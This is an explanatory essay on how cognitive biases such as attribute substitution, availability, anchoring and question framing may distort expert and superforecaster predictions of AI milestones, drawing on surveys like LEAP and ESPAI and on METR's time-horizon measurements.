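# Cognitive biases in expert forecasts of AI milestones, and whether deliberate thinking corrects them

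## What is an expert asked to forecast, and what do System 1 and System 2 have to do with it?

Forecasts of AI milestones are estimates of when artificial intelligence will first be able to do something specific, such as win a gold medal in mathematics or do every job better than people. Policymakers routinely ask experts for such dates. Since about 1970, psychologists have studied how people judge uncertain quantities, and have found that both experts and laypeople tend to err in consistent directions. According to a popular account, quick intuition (System 1) produces these errors and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2) can correct them. Applied to AI, this account suggests that experts rely too heavily on the latest impressive result and that careful reflection would correct their dates.

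Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the organisers of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey about the future of AI, asked experts and other forecasters when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw a 50% chance of this happening in 2030 or earlier. The median superforecaster (a person with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitics and economics) answered 2028, and the median member of the public answered 2037.

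To reason their way to such a date, a panelist needs to have a definition of success, know AI's current level and how fast it is rising, and have some idea of how wrong all of this might be.

### The eight-hour question, worked through

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled human takes. For most tasks, METR measures this by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt them, then taking the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve relating the model's chance of success to task length. The curve falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure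 on long ones. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%.

*Time horizon* without a percentage usually means the horizon at a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, put 80% horizons at roughly a fifth of the 50% ones. If that ratio still holds, an eight-hour horizon at 80% corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 40 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, so the panelists were probably forecasting the date of a result that those tasks could not have measured reliably.

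An eight-hour horizon is also a narrower achievement than it sounds. METR times people who are new to the project, like a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who knew it would be quicker. The tasks are self-contained software work that a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no algorithm can score. METR (2026) adds that some work is worth handing to an AI only at a success rate of 98% or more. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on each task. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

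The 80% horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. To reach eight hours it had to grow by a factor of 5.3, which is about 2.4 doublings:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(8 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 2.4 × doubling time

A doubling every seven months puts the milestone in autumn 2027, and one every twelve months puts it in autumn 2028. An answer of 2030 implies a doubling time between 18 and 23 months.

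The same panelists also forecast the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026, and the median expert's answer was 3.4 hours (METR published a reading of 3 hours 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed). Growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months requires doubling about every seven months. Together, the two expert medians imply rapid growth until December 2026 and a sharp slowdown afterwards. This doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake, since the two medians may belong to different people, and some panelists may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown. But an expert who had written down a doubling time would have noticed the tension and either defended both answers or changed one.

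### Median years and probabilities

The word "median" has two meanings in these results. A person's median year is the year by which they think the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. The median expert is the one in the middle when the organisers put all the experts' answers in order. "The median expert says 2030" therefore means that about half the experts put their own median year at 2030 or sooner. In a probability forecast, the organisers instead choose the year, and the forecaster estimates the chance that the milestone will have arrived by then.

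A single year doesn't show how unsure a forecaster is, so many surveys ask for more than one point on the probability distribution. LEAP, for example, asks experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts forecast when more than half of LEAP's own panelists will agree that such a system exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it does happen, the median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

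It is tempting to shorten this to "experts expect AGI by 2050". Half of 80% is 40%, however, so the experts' overall chance for 2050 is nearer two in five, and their even-odds year falls some time later. (The sum is rough, since it combines medians from two separate answers.)

Both LEAP questions concern a capability milestone, a stated thing AI can do, defined precisely enough to tell when it was reached. The target question is the exact question a forecaster was asked, including all its conditions. Surveys of AI researchers have mostly used a more distant milestone, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such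 as sitting on a jury, to assume that science continues without major disruption, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The averaged curve gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

### Who gives the answers

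Grace and colleagues point out that AI researchers are experts in AI research, not in AI forecasting, and may lack the general skills that forecasting requires. Superforecasters have demonstrated those skills. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) uses the term only for people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency, or who did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Their record comes from geopolitical questions, and whether it carries over to AI needs to be tested.

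Leaders of AI companies mostly publish their forecasts in essays and interviews. Murphy and colleagues summarise these forecasts as predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Of their panel's three scenarios for 2030, "rapid progress" is the closest to what the leaders describe, and the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would look most like it. Members of the public serve mainly as a comparison group, and on most questions they expect slower progress than the experts.

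These are the main exercises:

- Müller and Bostrom's survey, published in 2016, found roughly a 50% chance of HLMI by mid-century, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts.
- The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) put near-identical questions to researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The last round, which Grace and colleagues describe, drew 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues.
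- The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament rewarded superforecasters and subject experts both for accurate forecasts about dangers to humanity, AI among them, and for persuasive arguments.
- LEAP began in June 2025 and had 339 experts when its first results came out. It returns to the same people, so its organisers can follow how individuals change their minds.
- In Delphi studies, experts answer anonymously, receive feedback on the group's answers and revise their own. A 2025 review covered 13 such studies of AI futures.

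### How a person can produce a date without doing the sums

The arithmetic above isn't hard, but a panelist can type "2030" without doing any of it. Dual-process theory addresses what happens in that case. The version most relevant here comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, and *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (Kahneman, 2003) states it compactly.

System 1 refers to thinking that is fast, automatic and effortless and works by association. System 2 refers to thinking that is slow and effortful, proceeds step by step, and can follow rules. System 1 produces an answer, and System 2 monitors it and can endorse, adjust or replace it. Kahneman acknowledges that describing these as two "systems" with jobs to do is a figure of speech, and psychologists still argue over how well it fits the mind.

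System 2 usually monitors System 1's answers only lightly. Frederick's best-known puzzle concerns a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Nearly everyone is drawn to answer that the ball costs 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so the ball must cost 5 cents. Checking this takes a few seconds, yet 47 of 93 Princeton students and 164 of 293 University of Michigan students gave a wrong answer. These students could plainly do the sum, but they trusted an answer that looked about right.

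One common way such an answer arises is through what Kahneman and Frederick call attribute substitution, in which a person faced with a hard question answers an easier, related one, usually without noticing. In *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, the Nobel lecture that the 2003 article revises, Kahneman (2002) describes this as happening when the quantity asked for is hard to reach, a related quantity comes easily to mind, and System 2 does not reject the substitution.

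The classic demonstration, a 1973 experiment, is a prediction task. Kahneman and Amos Tversky described an imaginary graduate student, Tom W., as intelligent, uncreative, fond of order and given to corny puns. One group of participants ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another group, graduate students in psychology, ranked the same fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. A third group estimated each field's share of graduate students, and their average estimates ranged from 20% for humanities and education to 3% for library science.

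The experimenters had written the sketch to fit the small fields. They also told the people judging likelihood that it was based on personality tests of doubtful validity, taken when Tom was in high school. With evidence that poor, it is sensible to rely on the size of the fields. Instead, the participants' rankings of likelihood matched the other group's rankings of resemblance almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98) and correlated negatively with the estimated sizes (−0.63).

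This example meets all three conditions. The probability that a particular stranger studies library science is hard to work out. Tom's resemblance to a librarian comes to mind at once. Almost none of the participants stopped to consider that very few students study library science, though any of them could have. Kahneman writes that such people understand the question they were asked but "simply fail to notice that they are answering a different one".

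An easier quantity can also come to mind because of something that just happened. Kahneman cites a survey that asked students how happy they were with life in general and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The correlation between the two answers was 0.12 when the happiness question came first and 0.66 when the dating question came first. Kahneman infers that thinking about dates left students with a feeling about their romantic lives, which they then reported as their happiness with life. This is the more suggestive of the two experiments for AI forecasts, because an impressive result in the week's news might stay in a forecaster's mind in the same way, though this is an analogy, since none of these participants was forecasting AI.

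This can happen to experts too. *Representativeness Revisited* (Kahneman and Frederick, 2012; first published in 2002) describes a 1969 survey of 84 people at two psychology meetings, including some who had written statistics textbooks. The respondents put too much trust in results from small samples. Most of them could have found the right answers with a quick calculation, but they answered intuitively instead.

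### Availability, anchoring, bias and noise

Availability means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Kahneman gives the example of asking what proportion of long-distance relationships break up within a year. A person who recalls two or three quick break-ups may give a high figure. This is a case of attribute substitution, because the person has judged ease of recall instead of the proportion. Similarly, an AI forecaster might judge research mathematics to be nearly solved because a recent success is easy to recall, or far from solved because a recent blunder is.

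Anchoring means starting from a number at hand and adjusting too little away from it. Kahneman distinguishes it from substitution because the person is still thinking about the right quantity, but has one value of it too firmly in mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists anchoring among the known limitations of expert surveys, and it could have affected one of LEAP's forecasts. In an early round, the organisers asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, and told respondents that the current figure was 2%. A later version of the underlying study put the figure between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert forecast was 18%. The low starting number may have held that forecast down, but to test this, Murphy and colleagues would have had to randomly assign respondents to see different numbers.

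Bias is error that leans consistently one way, and noise is error that scatters. Suppose that a milestone arrives in 2027. Forecasts of 2031, 2032 and 2033 have a bias of five years and hardly any noise. Forecasts of 2023, 2025, 2029 and 2031 have no bias, because they average out at 2027, but a good deal of noise. For any set of forecasts of the same event,

mean squared error = bias² + variance

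which gives about 25 + 0.7 for the late group and 0 + 10 for the scattered one. The distinction has a practical side: averaging many people's forecasts cancels much of the noise and does nothing about a bias they share.

Disagreement between forecasters is not necessarily noise, because some of it may reflect knowledge that one expert has and another lacks. Murphy and colleagues found that 51% of the variation in their experts' forecasts came from differences between people and 49% from the uncertainty each person expressed.

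### Two claims, and what a missed date can prove

The popular account makes two claims about AI forecasts. The first is that forecasters overreact to striking recent results, meaning new, widely noticed achievements or disappointments that are fresh in their minds. They overreact if they revise their milestone dates by more than the new evidence warrants, so an achievement would make their dates too early and a disappointment would make them too late. Forecasters should revise their dates when they learn something new, and they can also err by revising too little, which is underreaction.

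Kahneman's account casts doubt on the other claim, that deliberate adjustment removes the distortion. When people notice that an intuition has misled them, they usually adjust it, but usually too little, because the first impression acts as an anchor. Kahneman also warns that people can put added effort into defending a judgement they have already made. On this account, we should therefore expect only a partial correction even when System 2 works as it should.

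A wrong forecast does not by itself show that an expert is biased. An expert's median year is the year by which they think a milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived. If the median is 2030 and the milestone arrives in 2027, it has arrived within the period to which the expert gave a 50% chance. Over many questions, an unbiased forecaster should see about half the milestones arrive before the median year and half after it. Murphy and colleagues explain that the true value should likewise fall below a forecaster's 25th-percentile estimate in a quarter of cases.

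A long run of misses on the same side is better evidence of bias, though weaker than it looks. If ten milestones were independent, the chance that all ten would arrive before an unbiased forecaster's median years would be 1 in 1,024. But AI milestones are strongly related. When overall progress is faster than expected, milestones in coding, mathematics and translation may all arrive early, so ten misses can amount to one surprise. In the extreme case where every milestone depends on a single pace of progress, the chance of ten early arrivals is close to one in two.

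Even a recurring error can have several causes. Forecasters may have lacked information that only a few companies had. Investment may have grown in a way that no one could reasonably have foreseen, or respondents may have read the question differently from the people who later judged the outcome. To attribute an error to availability or anchoring, a researcher needs evidence about how the forecasters reached their answers. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign which forecasters see a striking result, to test for availability, or a starting number, to test for anchoring, before they give a date.

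## Which easier questions might forecasters be answering instead?

To say that forecasters answer an easier question explains little until someone names that question. Different substitutes would cause different errors, and some of them would make dates too late. There are five main candidates:

| Question asked | Easier question | Error to expect |
|---|---|---|
| When will the milestone arrive? | How impressive was the latest model? | Too early after a triumph, too late after a disappointment |
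| How hard is this for a machine? | How hard is it for a person? | Too late for tasks people find hard, too early for tasks they find easy |
| Will AI have this ability in the real world? | Will AI beat the benchmark? | Usually too early |
| How many steps remain? | Is this a step towards general intelligence? | Too early |
| How will this question resolve? | What do I think will happen? | Either direction |

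Some of the best evidence of how forecasters reason comes from a survey about 2025 by the website AI Digest. Its 421 respondents predicted benchmark scores, risk ratings and company revenues for the end of that year, and a few dozen explained their answers to each question. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later reviewed the explanations. Most respondents were fairly junior, since 73% claimed some experience in AI and four-fifths of those had five years or less. The written reasons are also limited evidence, because people who haven't noticed that they switched questions will seldom write it down. At most, a reader can hope to find an explanation that addresses only the easier question.

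### How impressive was the latest model?

People form an impression of a new model within minutes, but estimating when a milestone will be reached takes effort. Kahneman's Nobel lecture describes research by Paul Slovic and colleagues on how people can use an immediate good or bad feeling in place of a much more complicated judgement, such as one about the costs and benefits of a technology or the economic prospects of an industry. Forecasters excited about a model could give an early date for a milestone in the same way.

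Memory may add to the problem. In a study by Kahneman and Donald Redelmeier, patients reported their pain every minute during a colonoscopy and afterwards rated the whole procedure. The procedures lasted from 4 to 66 minutes, yet the ratings were almost unrelated to duration (a correlation of 0.03). They correlated at 0.67 with the average of the pain at its worst and the pain at the end. If people remember AI progress in the same way, their impression of it will depend more on the most spectacular result and the latest one than on the rate of improvement, which is what a forecaster needs. This is a guess by analogy, and memory of pain may be a poor model for memory of progress.

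An impression of how plausible an event is also doesn't specify a time period. In *Cognitive Biases*, the notes to a forecasting course, Dworkin and Steinhardt ask students for the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 4 or more in the Bay Area in the next month, and then in the next year. Someone who says 15% for the month should say about 86% for the year if the months are independent, because 1 − 0.85¹² ≈ 0.86. Many people give a second answer that is far from what their first implies. A forecaster who is rating how plausible a milestone feels could give similarly inconsistent probabilities for 2030 and 2040.

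The AI Digest survey contains one likely example of forecasters answering an easier question. While it was open, OpenAI's model o3 raised the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, from 2% to about 25%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast made before o3 was about 30% below the eventual score, and the median made afterwards was about 10% above it. Epoch AI's writer, who also guessed too high, admits to reading too much into o3. Still, forecasters were right to revise sharply upwards, and only the last part of the revision overshot.

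### How hard is it for a person?

Moravec's paradox is the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that computers can match adults at intelligence tests or checkers comparatively easily, but struggle to match a one-year-old at perception and movement. He explained it by evolution, arguing that the sensory and motor parts of the brain encode a billion years of experience, while deliberate reasoning is a thin layer on top. People don't notice how much work goes into seeing or walking, so how hard a task feels to them is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine.

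In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that AI researchers keep forgetting that tasks easy for people can be hard for machines, and the reverse. One of her examples is a 2016 rule of thumb from the deep-learning researcher Andrew Ng, who said that if a typical person can do a mental task in under a second, AI can probably automate it now or soon. Ng was openly using how hard a task is for people to forecast when AI will do it. By that standard, driving looks close, since much of it takes no conscious thought, and research mathematics looks far away. Mitchell recalls that several carmakers promised self-driving cars for 2020 and that none of the predictions came true.

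Mitchell uses the paradox mainly to explain why optimists are disappointed, but it also gives a reason to expect some milestones sooner. In a 2021 forum discussion of Mitchell's paper, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that if chess and Go turned out to be easy for machines, other things that people find hard may be easy too.

The most likely example of this substitution in the AI Digest survey involves Cybench, a set of problems from professional hacking competitions. The median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI suspects that one reason was how respondents talked about difficulty. They said they expected the benchmark to be hard and did not extrapolate from the scores AI had already achieved, and it isn't clear how they got from "hard" to a number. They may have meant hard for the professionals who compete on these problems, but they could equally have meant hard for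 AI, and their explanations don't show which.

FrontierMath is a clearer example. About a quarter of its problems are at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level. Epoch AI's writer expected models to solve most of the graduate-level problems and so thought a score as high as 75% was reasonable, but the result was 40.7%. The writer later concluded that these levels of human education don't cleanly separate the problems AI can solve from those it can't. A model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument, without doing the mathematics that makes the problem hard for a student. Judging problems by how hard they are for people made this forecast too high, but would have made a forecast for Cybench too low.

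Some forecasters were wrong even though they considered how hard a task was for machines rather than for humans. OSWorld tests simple computer chores, such as adding page numbers to a document. Respondents who gave low forecasts argued that the chores needed visual skills, which language models tend to lack. They were answering the right question but didn't know, as few people did at the time, that a model can do many of the chores without looking at the screen.

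### Will AI beat the benchmark?

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that researchers misled themselves by giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling such a part "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed it understood something. Mitchell applies McDermott's complaint to benchmarks. Researchers have named tests after reading comprehension and language understanding, machines have outscored people on them, and journalists have reported that computers read better than humans. But each test covers a narrow version of the skill, and a model can sometimes score well by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions.

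A forecaster who answers the benchmark question will therefore tend to predict the real ability too early. RE-Bench, which METR built to measure how far AI can automate AI research, has seven machine-learning tasks with clear goals and quick feedback. Real AI research can involve many jobs at once and millions of lines of code. As Epoch AI points out, a high score on RE-Bench doesn't imply that AI can take over the research. Forecasts could also be too late if companies find uses for AI that no benchmark measures, and the leading AI companies' revenue in 2025 did exceed the survey's forecasts.

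AI Digest respondents who expected HLMI before 2030 also tended to predict higher FrontierMath scores. This could happen if people based their HLMI dates on benchmarks, but also if some people simply expected everything to go faster. A forecaster can expect high benchmark scores without expecting HLMI soon. Epoch AI cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who expects the most advanced AI to take decades. His disagreement with forecasters who expect it within a few years is largely about how well benchmark scores measure progress towards HLMI.

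Forecasters can distinguish the benchmark from the ability when someone raises the difference. In early 2026 the LEAP panel considered when AI would overtake top human forecasters on a test called ForecastBench. According to the organisers' summary, panelists expected this within a few years but disagreed about how much it would mean. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that even this summary left out too much of what the superforecasters said. Good Judgment earns its money from superforecasters, so it has a stake. Still, at least some panelists clearly did not think that beating top humans on the test would make AI the better forecaster.

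### Is this a step towards general intelligence?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's phrase "first-step fallacy" for the belief that AI research has been moving along a continuum that ends in general intelligence, so that any improvement counts as progress towards it. His brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell revived the argument in 2021, noting that people had hailed the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 as steps towards general intelligence.

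Whether an advance is a step toward general intelligence is a separate question from how many steps remain, and answering one helps little in answering the other. Suppose a forecaster thinks general intelligence could need ten more advances or a thousand. One new advance would be a tenth of what is needed in the first case and a thousandth in the second. Unless the advance also helps show which number is closer, the forecaster should barely change the predicted date.

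Mitchell's early examples fit the pattern well. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But her examples about Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3 come from publicity and news coverage that gave no dates, and none of the AI Digest explanations that Epoch AI describes follows this pattern. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that recent forecasters commit the fallacy.

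Some critics also reject part of the argument. Ngo thinks it misleading to deny that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence, because GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples. If Ngo is right about this generality, GPT-3 did provide evidence about the route to general intelligence. By contrast, *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"* agrees that the fallacy occurs and links it to the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long a project will take. On this view, researchers assume that progress will continue at its current rate when they should expect diminishing returns. On Cybench, however, forecasters would have been more accurate if they had trusted the trend.

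Laypeople, at least, seem to infer general ability from narrow success. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing contrary evidence.

### What do I think will happen?

In *Cognitive Biases* (2022), Jacob Steinhardt, who teaches the forecasting course mentioned above, describes making this substitution himself. The question was what users of the forecasting site Metaculus would predict, on a given day, about whether the Omicron variant of Covid was deadlier than Delta. He says he mostly thought about whether Omicron was deadlier, when he should have been modelling Metaculus users.

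A similar substitution affected LEAP's 23% figure for "rapid progress" by 2030, this time in the reporting. Murphy and colleagues asked panelists to forecast which of three scenarios the panel would choose in 2030, but reported the answer as the chance that the world would match that scenario. These can differ widely. Someone who was sure that progress would be moderate, but that 23% of panelists would call it rapid, would answer 23% if asked about the panel's votes and 0% if asked about the world. After readers objected, the organisers changed the wording in their paper and in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Nobody knows how many panelists had answered the question about the world instead. If most of them had, the original report may still have described their beliefs fairly well.

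Asking forecasters two related questions is one way to find out whether they answer one in place of the other. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts about when computers might have conscious experience, asked respondents for their own probability and for their estimate of the median answer among their peers. It discusses reasons respondents might have underestimated how common short timelines were among their peers, such as social pressure to keep quiet about them. Respondents who answered the question about their peers by considering only their own beliefs would have given the same number twice.

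The measures used in forecasting questions can change or disappear. AI Digest showed its respondents a FrontierMath score of about 25% from OpenAI's internal test, but the question resolved on Epoch AI's tests, where o3's best score was 18.7%. This change may explain part of the apparent overreaction to o3. OSWorld's maintainers replaced or altered most of its tasks in July 2025. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks, so a question about its persuasion rating could not be resolved.

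Thinking about how a question will resolve doesn't guarantee a better forecast. Epoch AI's other explanation for the low Cybench forecasts is that respondents expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, since these would suggest that their models were good at cyberattacks and invite scrutiny. These respondents considered the factor that Steinhardt forgot, but gave it too much weight.

### How could anyone test for substitution?

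Kahneman and Frederick test for this with what they call the heuristic elicitation design. One group judges the target, another judges the easier attribute suspected of replacing it, and the researchers compare the answers. The Tom W. experiment used this design, and so did one about Linda, a fictional philosophy graduate with a history of activism. One group ranked eight descriptions of her present life by how well they fitted her, and another ranked them by probability. Kahneman reports that the two groups' average rankings correlated at 0.99. In the probability group, 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller", though it can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

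A high correlation alone does not show that people answered an easier question instead. When other participants judged the home team's chances in 20 basketball games, their probabilities also correlated at 0.99 with ratings of the teams' relative strength. But strength is a sensible basis for predicting who will win, and Kahneman grants that people may reasonably interpret the question that way. The Tom W. result is stronger evidence of substitution because resemblance and the size of the fields supported opposite predictions. A good test needs cases where the easier question and the target question have different answers.

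Each group also needs to see only one question, because people who see both may notice the difference and correct themselves. Kahneman describes an experiment in which inexperienced traders bid on sports cards. Those who saw a set of ten good cards offered $4.05 on average, and those who saw the same ten cards plus three in poor condition offered $1.82. When traders saw both sets, they offered $2.89 for the smaller and $3.32 for the larger.

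For AI milestones, the test could go as follows:

1. Choose 24 milestones so that human difficulty is unrelated to the speed of AI progress. Six would be hard for people with AI scores rising quickly, six hard with scores rising slowly, six easy with scores rising quickly, and six easy with scores rising slowly. LEAP's question about eight-hour software tasks could be one of them.
2. Randomly split 150 AI researchers into three groups of 50. One group gives a median year for each milestone. Another rates how hard each task is for a competent adult, with no mention of AI. The last rates how impressive the latest AI result on each task was.
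3. Calculate a trend date for each milestone from past scores, using a rule fixed in advance.
4. Average each group's answers and see how closely the forecast years follow the trend dates, the difficulty ratings and the impressiveness ratings.

If the forecasters are extrapolating, their years should follow the trend dates and have little to do with human difficulty. If they are answering the easier question, the years should follow the difficulty ratings instead. With 24 milestones, a correlation above about 0.4 would be unlikely to arise by chance. The researchers could also fit the equation

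forecast year = a + b × human difficulty + c × trend date

and, once the milestones have arrived, fit it again with the actual years. A larger b for the forecasts than for the actual years would mean that forecasters had given human difficulty more weight than it deserved. The second fit might take a long time to complete, so it would make sense to include plenty of near-term milestones.

No published study appears to have run a test like this on people who forecast AI milestones. In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, Roy-Stang and Davies (2025) argue that availability, representativeness and neglect of base rates could distort judgements of when milestones will arrive. They propose experiments but do not report any.

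The closest evidence comes from an experiment with laypeople in Dreyfuss and Raux's *Human Learning about AI* (2024). They measured the difficulty of 414 multiple-choice problems from school mathematics tests by the share of people who got each one wrong. The version of ChatGPT available in August 2023 answered 82% of the same problems correctly, and its success was essentially unrelated to their difficulty for humans. The researchers paid 222 people to predict whether a randomly chosen person had solved each problem, and 911 others to predict whether ChatGPT had. Neither group knew about the other.

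For every 10-percentage-point increase in a problem's difficulty for humans, predictions of human success fell by about 6.5 points and predictions of ChatGPT's success fell by about 3.2. People gave ChatGPT a roughly 90% chance on the easiest problems and a 65% chance on the hardest, but its actual success rate was about the same throughout. They partly substituted human difficulty for ChatGPT's difficulty, relying on it about half as much as when they predicted human success.

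Single results also changed participants' expectations. A success raised them more when the problem was one that people find hard, and a failure lowered them more when the problem was easy. In a later task, each participant could assign easy and hard problems to either an AI or a human. The best policy was to use the AI only for the hard ones. When the experimenters gave the AI a name and a human manner, 34% of participants assigned it every problem, compared with 15% when the experimenters presented it as a black box.

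*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found a related pattern when participants predicted how GPT-4o would decide on a person's behalf. On average, their predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Other evidence fits less well. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 people an AI that made mistakes on easier or harder diagrams. People used the AI less when it made more mistakes, but mistakes on easy diagrams reduced use no more than mistakes on hard ones. This experiment measured what people did, whereas Dreyfuss and Raux mostly measured what they believed, which may explain the difference. None of these participants was an AI expert, and none predicted a date. Experts know far more about machines, and it is unclear whether they rely on human difficulty in the same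 way.

### When is a proxy good enough?

If the test did show that experts' dates follow how hard tasks are for humans, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his collaborators would not automatically call this an error. They have long argued that simple rules of thumb suit situations where information is scarce, and that such rules can predict as well as more elaborate methods or better. Nobody can observe the arrival date of a future milestone, so a forecaster has to use an observable proxy, such as human difficulty or a trend in benchmark scores.

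Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1974 that heuristics are generally "quite useful". In their example, people judge how far away a mountain is partly by how blurred it looks. This works well in ordinary weather, but makes mountains seem too far away in fog and too close on very clear days. Dreyfuss and Raux likewise decline to call their result a simple bias. Someone who knows little about how an AI works needs some starting point, and what people find difficult is an understandable one.

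The dispute is then over how much weight the proxy should get, and there is a standard answer. If a proxy and a target have a correlation of r, and we measure both in standard deviations from their averages, the best linear prediction is

predicted target = r × proxy

If a milestone is two standard deviations harder for people than average, and the correlation between human difficulty and arrival date is 0.3, a forecaster should expect it to arrive 0.6 standard deviations later than average. A forecaster who expects it two standard deviations later has treated human difficulty as if it were arrival date, which would be a bias even by Gigerenzer's standard.

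For AI, the right value of r varies a great deal across tasks. It was about zero for Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics problems, but on METR's software tasks, AI succeeds less often the longer a task takes a skilled person. Forecasters therefore have a good reason to use human difficulty as a guide for software, but may not have one for school mathematics or household robots.

Most forecasters have had little chance to learn where the proxy works. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that experts necessarily lack track records on AGI, which makes it hard to check whether their probabilities are sound. However, enough near-term milestones have now arrived to estimate r for at least some kinds of task. Until someone does this, we won't know how strong a reason "this looks hard" is for a forecast. The Cybench respondents also had a record of past scores to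 weigh alongside that impression.

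## How much does the wording of the question change the date?

A forecast can depend on how the question is worded as well as on how hard the milestone looks. Several surveys have tested this by changing only the form of the question, and AI researchers usually gave different dates, sometimes decades apart.

### One curve, two ways to ask about it

ESPAI randomly assigns half its respondents to a fixed-years framing. For HLMI, these respondents give the probability that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half get a fixed-probabilities framing and give the number of years until the probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. Each respondent keeps the same framing for every timing question.

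The two framings are logically equivalent. In the fixed-years framing, the organisers choose a number of years and the person gives the probability that HLMI will arrive within that time. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the organisers choose a probability and the person gives the number of years. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years should answer "50%" when asked about 20 years and "20 years" when asked about 50%.

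Real respondents gave quite different answers depending on whether they were asked for years or probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the raw 2023 answers. People asked for years gave medians of 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI and 20 years for a 50% chance. People asked for probabilities gave medians of 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. After fitting and averaging curves, Grace and colleagues found much the same ratio, with a 50% chance within 17 years when respondents named years and within 34 when they named probabilities. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the survey's combined HLMI date moved between 2022 and 2023.

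The effect also appears for nearer milestones. For the job of retail salesperson, the median fixed-years respondent gave a 50% chance of automation by 2043. Only about 15% of fixed-probabilities respondents gave 2043 or later as the year when the chance would reach 50%.

Asking about fixed years has produced later dates than asking about fixed probabilities in every round with published results. For the 2016 round, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, report framing effects in all their prediction questions and in pilot studies. In their regression on the logarithm of years until HLMI, the coefficient for fixed probabilities was −0.34 (p = 0.044), which corresponds to timelines about 29% shorter (e^−0.34 ≈ 0.71). Grace and colleagues report later dates from fixed years in 2022 as well. A fourth round took place in 2024, but Grace's *FAQ* on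 the survey's methods lists its results as still to come.

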